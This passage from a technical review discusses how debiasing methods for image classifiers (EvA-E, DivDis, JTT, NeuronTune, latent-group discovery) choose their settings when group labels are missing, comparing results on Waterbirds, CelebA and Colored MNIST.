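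| Dataset | Images for choosing the ratio | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 512 digits with the colours evenly mixed | Accuracy |
| BAR | A random half of the test set | Accuracy |
| Waterbirds | Validation set | Worst-group accuracy |
| CelebA | Validation set | Average over the four groups |

The measures for Waterbirds and CelebA require a group label for every validation image. The measures for the other two datasets don't, but they require images that break the usual link between feature and label, and the training sets contain none. The choice of images can matter a lot. Tiwari and Shenoy's feature sieve lost about six points on BAR when they tuned it on ordinary scenes instead of unusual ones. He et al. report results for EvA-E only when it is tuned on unusual scenes.

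Many other methods depend on group labels in the same way. In their main comparison on images, Zheng and colleagues list six methods, including JTT and DFR, that use group labels in the validation set but not in the training set. They also say that choosing a robust model without group labels is difficult.

### Why ordinary validation images are not enough

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, the paper that introduced DivDis, explain the difficulty with a set of near-optimal classifiers:

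F^ε = {f : L(f) ≤ ε}

Here L(f) is the average loss of classifier f on the distribution that produced the training data, and ε is a small number. On the two-digit Colored MNIST, this set contains both a good digit classifier and a good colour classifier. They give nearly the same predictions on any image from that distribution, so testing them on held-out images from it does not help to choose between them.

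A weaker correlation can make the problem worse. In the earlier two-cue example, the classifier that kept the first cue was 95% accurate on data like the training set, and the one that erased it was 90% accurate. Choosing by accuracy on ordinary validation images would therefore lead to erasing nothing, even if the first cue were random in later data.

DivDis gets the missing information from the setting where the classifier will be used. It trains a network with two or more last layers, called heads, which all have to fit the labelled training data. On unlabelled images from the new setting, it also minimises the mutual information between each pair of heads:

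KL( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂) )

This is zero when the two predictions are statistically independent. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because one head could always give the opposite answer to the other while using the same feature. Lee and colleagues then label the 16 images on which the heads differ most and keep the head that classifies them best. With two classes and two heads, exactly one head is right whenever they disagree, and in some experiments a single label was enough.

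The same idea would suit EvA-E. One could run the candidates for different erase ratios on unlabelled images from the new setting and label only the images on which they disagree. The labeller could do this by recognising the bird, without knowing that the background was the problem.

### Tuning on mean accuracy

He and colleagues tested how much EvA-E depends on group labels for tuning by comparing it with JTT and DivDis on Waterbirds, using a ResNet-50. In one condition, they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on an unbiased validation set. In the other, they used mean accuracy, which needs no group labels, on validation data they describe as biased. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

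| Method | Tuned on worst-group accuracy | Tuned on mean accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 24.2 points |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 4.6 points |
| EvA-E | 86.6% | 85.8% | 0.8 points |

EvA-E loses only 0.8 points of worst-group accuracy. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, that is about five of the group's 642 test images. This result would be strong evidence that EvA-E can do without group labels altogether if the validation data really were biased, but He et al. do not specify what the biased set contained.

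The standard validation set for Waterbirds is not biased in this sense, because its designers balanced the backgrounds within each class, as *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) explains. A classifier that looked only at the background would score 50% on it, so plain mean accuracy already penalises reliance on the background. (He and colleagues give the share of bias-conflicting images in this set as 25% in one table, but their group counts imply 50%, the figure they use elsewhere.)

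"Mean accuracy" can also refer to a weighted average. When researchers report average test accuracy on Waterbirds, they usually weight each group by its share of the training set, so waterbirds on land count for only 1.2% of the average. An invented example with three classifiers shows how the choice of measure affects the outcome.

| | Relies on background | Relies on the bird | Favours "landbird" |
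|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.5% | 95% | 98% |
| Landbirds on water | 80% | 92% | 97% |
| Waterbirds on land | 60% | 87% | 74% |
| Waterbirds on water | 96% | 92% | 80% |
| Plain mean on the validation set | 87.2% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| Mean weighted by training shares | 97.5% | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| Accuracy on the worse class | 78.0% | 89.5% | 77.0% |

The classifier that relies on the background has the highest weighted mean. Its plain mean is more than five points below the highest, but the third classifier's plain mean is slightly above the second's because 78% of the validation images are landbirds. Computing the weighted mean also requires group labels for the validation images, so it isn't a realistic criterion for someone without them.

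JTT's settings seem not to have been chosen by plain mean accuracy on the standard set, since its worst-group accuracy of 62.5% is about what ordinary training achieves. JTT scored 84.2% when Zheng and colleagues tuned it by accuracy on the worse class of that set. The figures for JTT and DivDis may come from the DivDis paper, whose protocol He and colleagues say they follow. Lee and colleagues claim an improvement of over 15% on Waterbirds when tuning without annotations of the spurious attribute, which would fit the 18.5-point gap between JTT and DivDis. If the figures do come from that paper, EvA-E may have had different validation data from those methods.

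He and colleagues describe the composition of the data more clearly in a second experiment. They compared EvA-C with DFR while replacing bias-conflicting images in the extra Waterbirds data with bias-aligned ones, keeping the total number of images constant. They tuned both methods on mean accuracy, and the table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Share of bias-conflicting images | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
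|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvA-C | 92.1% | 92.5% | 91.2% | 87.8% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 89.0% | 86.6% | 83.2% |

EvA-C holds up better than DFR until the share falls to 30%, and then both drop by more than three points. The refit also uses the extra images, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the erase ratio. The experiment also doesn't go down to 5%, the share in the original training set and the one we would expect in images set aside before training. Running EvA-E with a 5% share and plain mean accuracy would directly test whether it can work without any unbiased data.

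### Sixteen unbiased images

Unbiased images are less of a burden if only a few are needed. He et al. varied the number of unbiased images on the two-digit Colored MNIST while keeping the number of biased training images at 2,048. They call their baseline without erasure "direct training."

| Unbiased images | 16 | 32 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 57.1% | 59.3% | 61.4% | 78.7% | 97.2% |
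| EvA-E | 92.9% | 93.0% | 93.1% | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| EvA-C | 91.6% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 98.9% |

With 16 images, EvA-E is within 0.2 points of its best score. It uses the images only to choose the erase ratio, which is much easier than fitting weights. A classifier that went by colour would get about 8 of the 16 right, and its chance of getting 14 or more is 0.2%. One that was 93% accurate on digits would get about 15. Sixteen images are enough to reject a colour classifier, but too few to distinguish 90% accuracy from 93%, since a single image changes the score by 6.25 points.

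The result shows that 16 unbiased images can be enough to choose the erase ratio. They are essential because any ratio that leaves either colour or digit information intact could score close to 100% on more red 0s and green 1s. Unbiased images are easy to produce when a computer colours digits at random, but in other settings someone has to suspect the bias before collecting them.

Natural images would probably require more labels. On Waterbirds, the candidates are likely to differ by a few points instead of forty. A random sample of 16 images with the validation set's proportions would also contain only one or two waterbirds on land. Labelling the images that the candidates disagree on would reduce this problem.

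### Selection by spuriousness scores

NeuronTune has no erase ratio, but its repeated refits produce many versions of the classifier. To choose among them, Zheng and colleagues use the spuriousness fitness score, or SFit, which adds up the absolute values of the channel scores:

SFit = Σᵢ Σₖ |score of channel i for class k|

They keep the version with the highest SFit. They argue that a high value means biased and unbiased channels are easy to tell apart, while a low value means the network tends to memorise individual examples. They report that the rule works in practice.

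It is not obvious why it should. The feature extractor is frozen, so SFit changes between versions mainly because different images are misclassified. In the earlier example with channels for water, trees, feet and bills, the two background channels contribute 6.9 of the total SFit of 8.6. Once a refit has removed the bias, errors should be about equally common on both backgrounds. The background channels would then have similar activations on correct and misclassified images, so their scores would shrink towards zero. Unless the scores for feet and bills grew by more than the background scores shrank, SFit would fall, and the rule would keep the biased version.

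Zheng and colleagues also selected models by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class that the model classifies less well. Measuring it requires only class labels. They compared NeuronTune with JTT and with AFR, which refits the last layer with more weight on images with high loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The usual selection criterion is SFit for NeuronTune and worst-group accuracy on validation images for JTT and AFR.

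| Method | Waterbirds, usual criterion | Waterbirds, worst class | CelebA, usual criterion | CelebA, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 84.2% | 81.1% | 52.3% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 68.7% |
| NeuronTune | 92.2% | 91.8% | 83.1% | 83.0% |

SFit beats worst-class accuracy by only 0.4 and 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. NeuronTune's robustness to missing group labels therefore seems to come mostly from the method itself, not from SFit. Like EvA-E, NeuronTune has few settings to get wrong.

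Without group labels, JTT and AFR lose at most 2.5 points on Waterbirds but 28.8 and 13.3 points on CelebA. This difference is consistent with the makeup of the validation sets. In Waterbirds, each class is balanced across backgrounds, while CelebA has so few blond men that a network could misclassify all of them and still score 94% on the blond class. Testing EvA-E with worst-class accuracy on CelebA would therefore be more informative than the comparison on Waterbirds.

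### Worst accuracy over discovered groups

Another option is to estimate the groups and use the worst accuracy among them. GEORGE, the clustering method mentioned earlier, selects its model by the worst accuracy over clusters of images. EVaLS (2025) uses the worst accuracy over inferred environments. This can work if the spurious feature is more reliable in some environments than in others, so that a classifier that depends on it does badly in at least one.

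Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, find groups with a tree of classifiers:

1. Train a network briefly, for one epoch on Waterbirds.
2. Within each class, assign correctly classified training images to an "easy" branch and misclassified ones to a "hard" branch.
3. Train a separate head for each branch. For a new image, the head with the highest output determines both the class and the branch.
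4. Sort the validation images by predicted branch and calculate the accuracy in each of the resulting groups.

The lowest of these accuracies is the pseudo worst-group accuracy. Garg and colleagues use it to tune settings and to decide when to stop training and whether to split the branches again.

The method assumes that the network's first predictions follow the spurious attribute except in a small proportion ε of cases. If ρ is the proportion of images in which this attribute matches the label, the share of bias-conflicting images among the errors is

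(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

For Waterbirds, with ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 72%. It drops to 32% if ε is 0.1, because even a low error rate on the large groups produces many errors. In practice, the hard branches captured 82% of landbirds on water, 74% of waterbirds on land and 73% of blond men.

Garg and colleagues tested whether the pseudo measure ranked versions of a network saved during training in the same order as true worst-group accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on CelebA. The CelebA correlation is more encouraging because that dataset's validation set is biased. The final networks reached worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 92.1% and 86.9% for DFR, which uses group labels.

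These correlations may overstate how well the measure would choose among finished classifiers, since both quantities tend to rise during training. The measure also groups images by predicted branch, so a branch's accuracy is the proportion of its images that belong to its class. Suppose one classifier sends 100 of the 133 waterbirds on land to the hard waterbird branch, along with 40 landbirds, making the branch 71% accurate. Another sends only 50 of those waterbirds, along with 5 landbirds, making it 91% accurate. The 83 waterbirds it misses join 467 landbirds in the easy landbird branch, which is still 85% accurate. If the other branches are more accurate, the pseudo measure ranks the second classifier higher, even though that classifier recognises 38% of the waterbirds on land, compared with 75% for the first.

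The correlation was only 0.43 on a handwritten-digit task in which the digit 8 was rare. Garg and colleagues attribute this to the network classifying many of the 8s correctly from the start, so its errors did not identify the group. Errors on BAR would be equally uninformative about the spurious feature if the validation images came from BAR's training distribution.

Using discovered groups to choose EvA-E's erase ratio would also mean making the same assumption twice. In the two-cue example, we could group held-out images by whether the original classifier labelled them correctly. Keeping the first cue would give 0% accuracy on the misclassified images, while erasing it would give 90% in both groups. Worst-group accuracy would therefore favour erasure whether the first cue was spurious or core.
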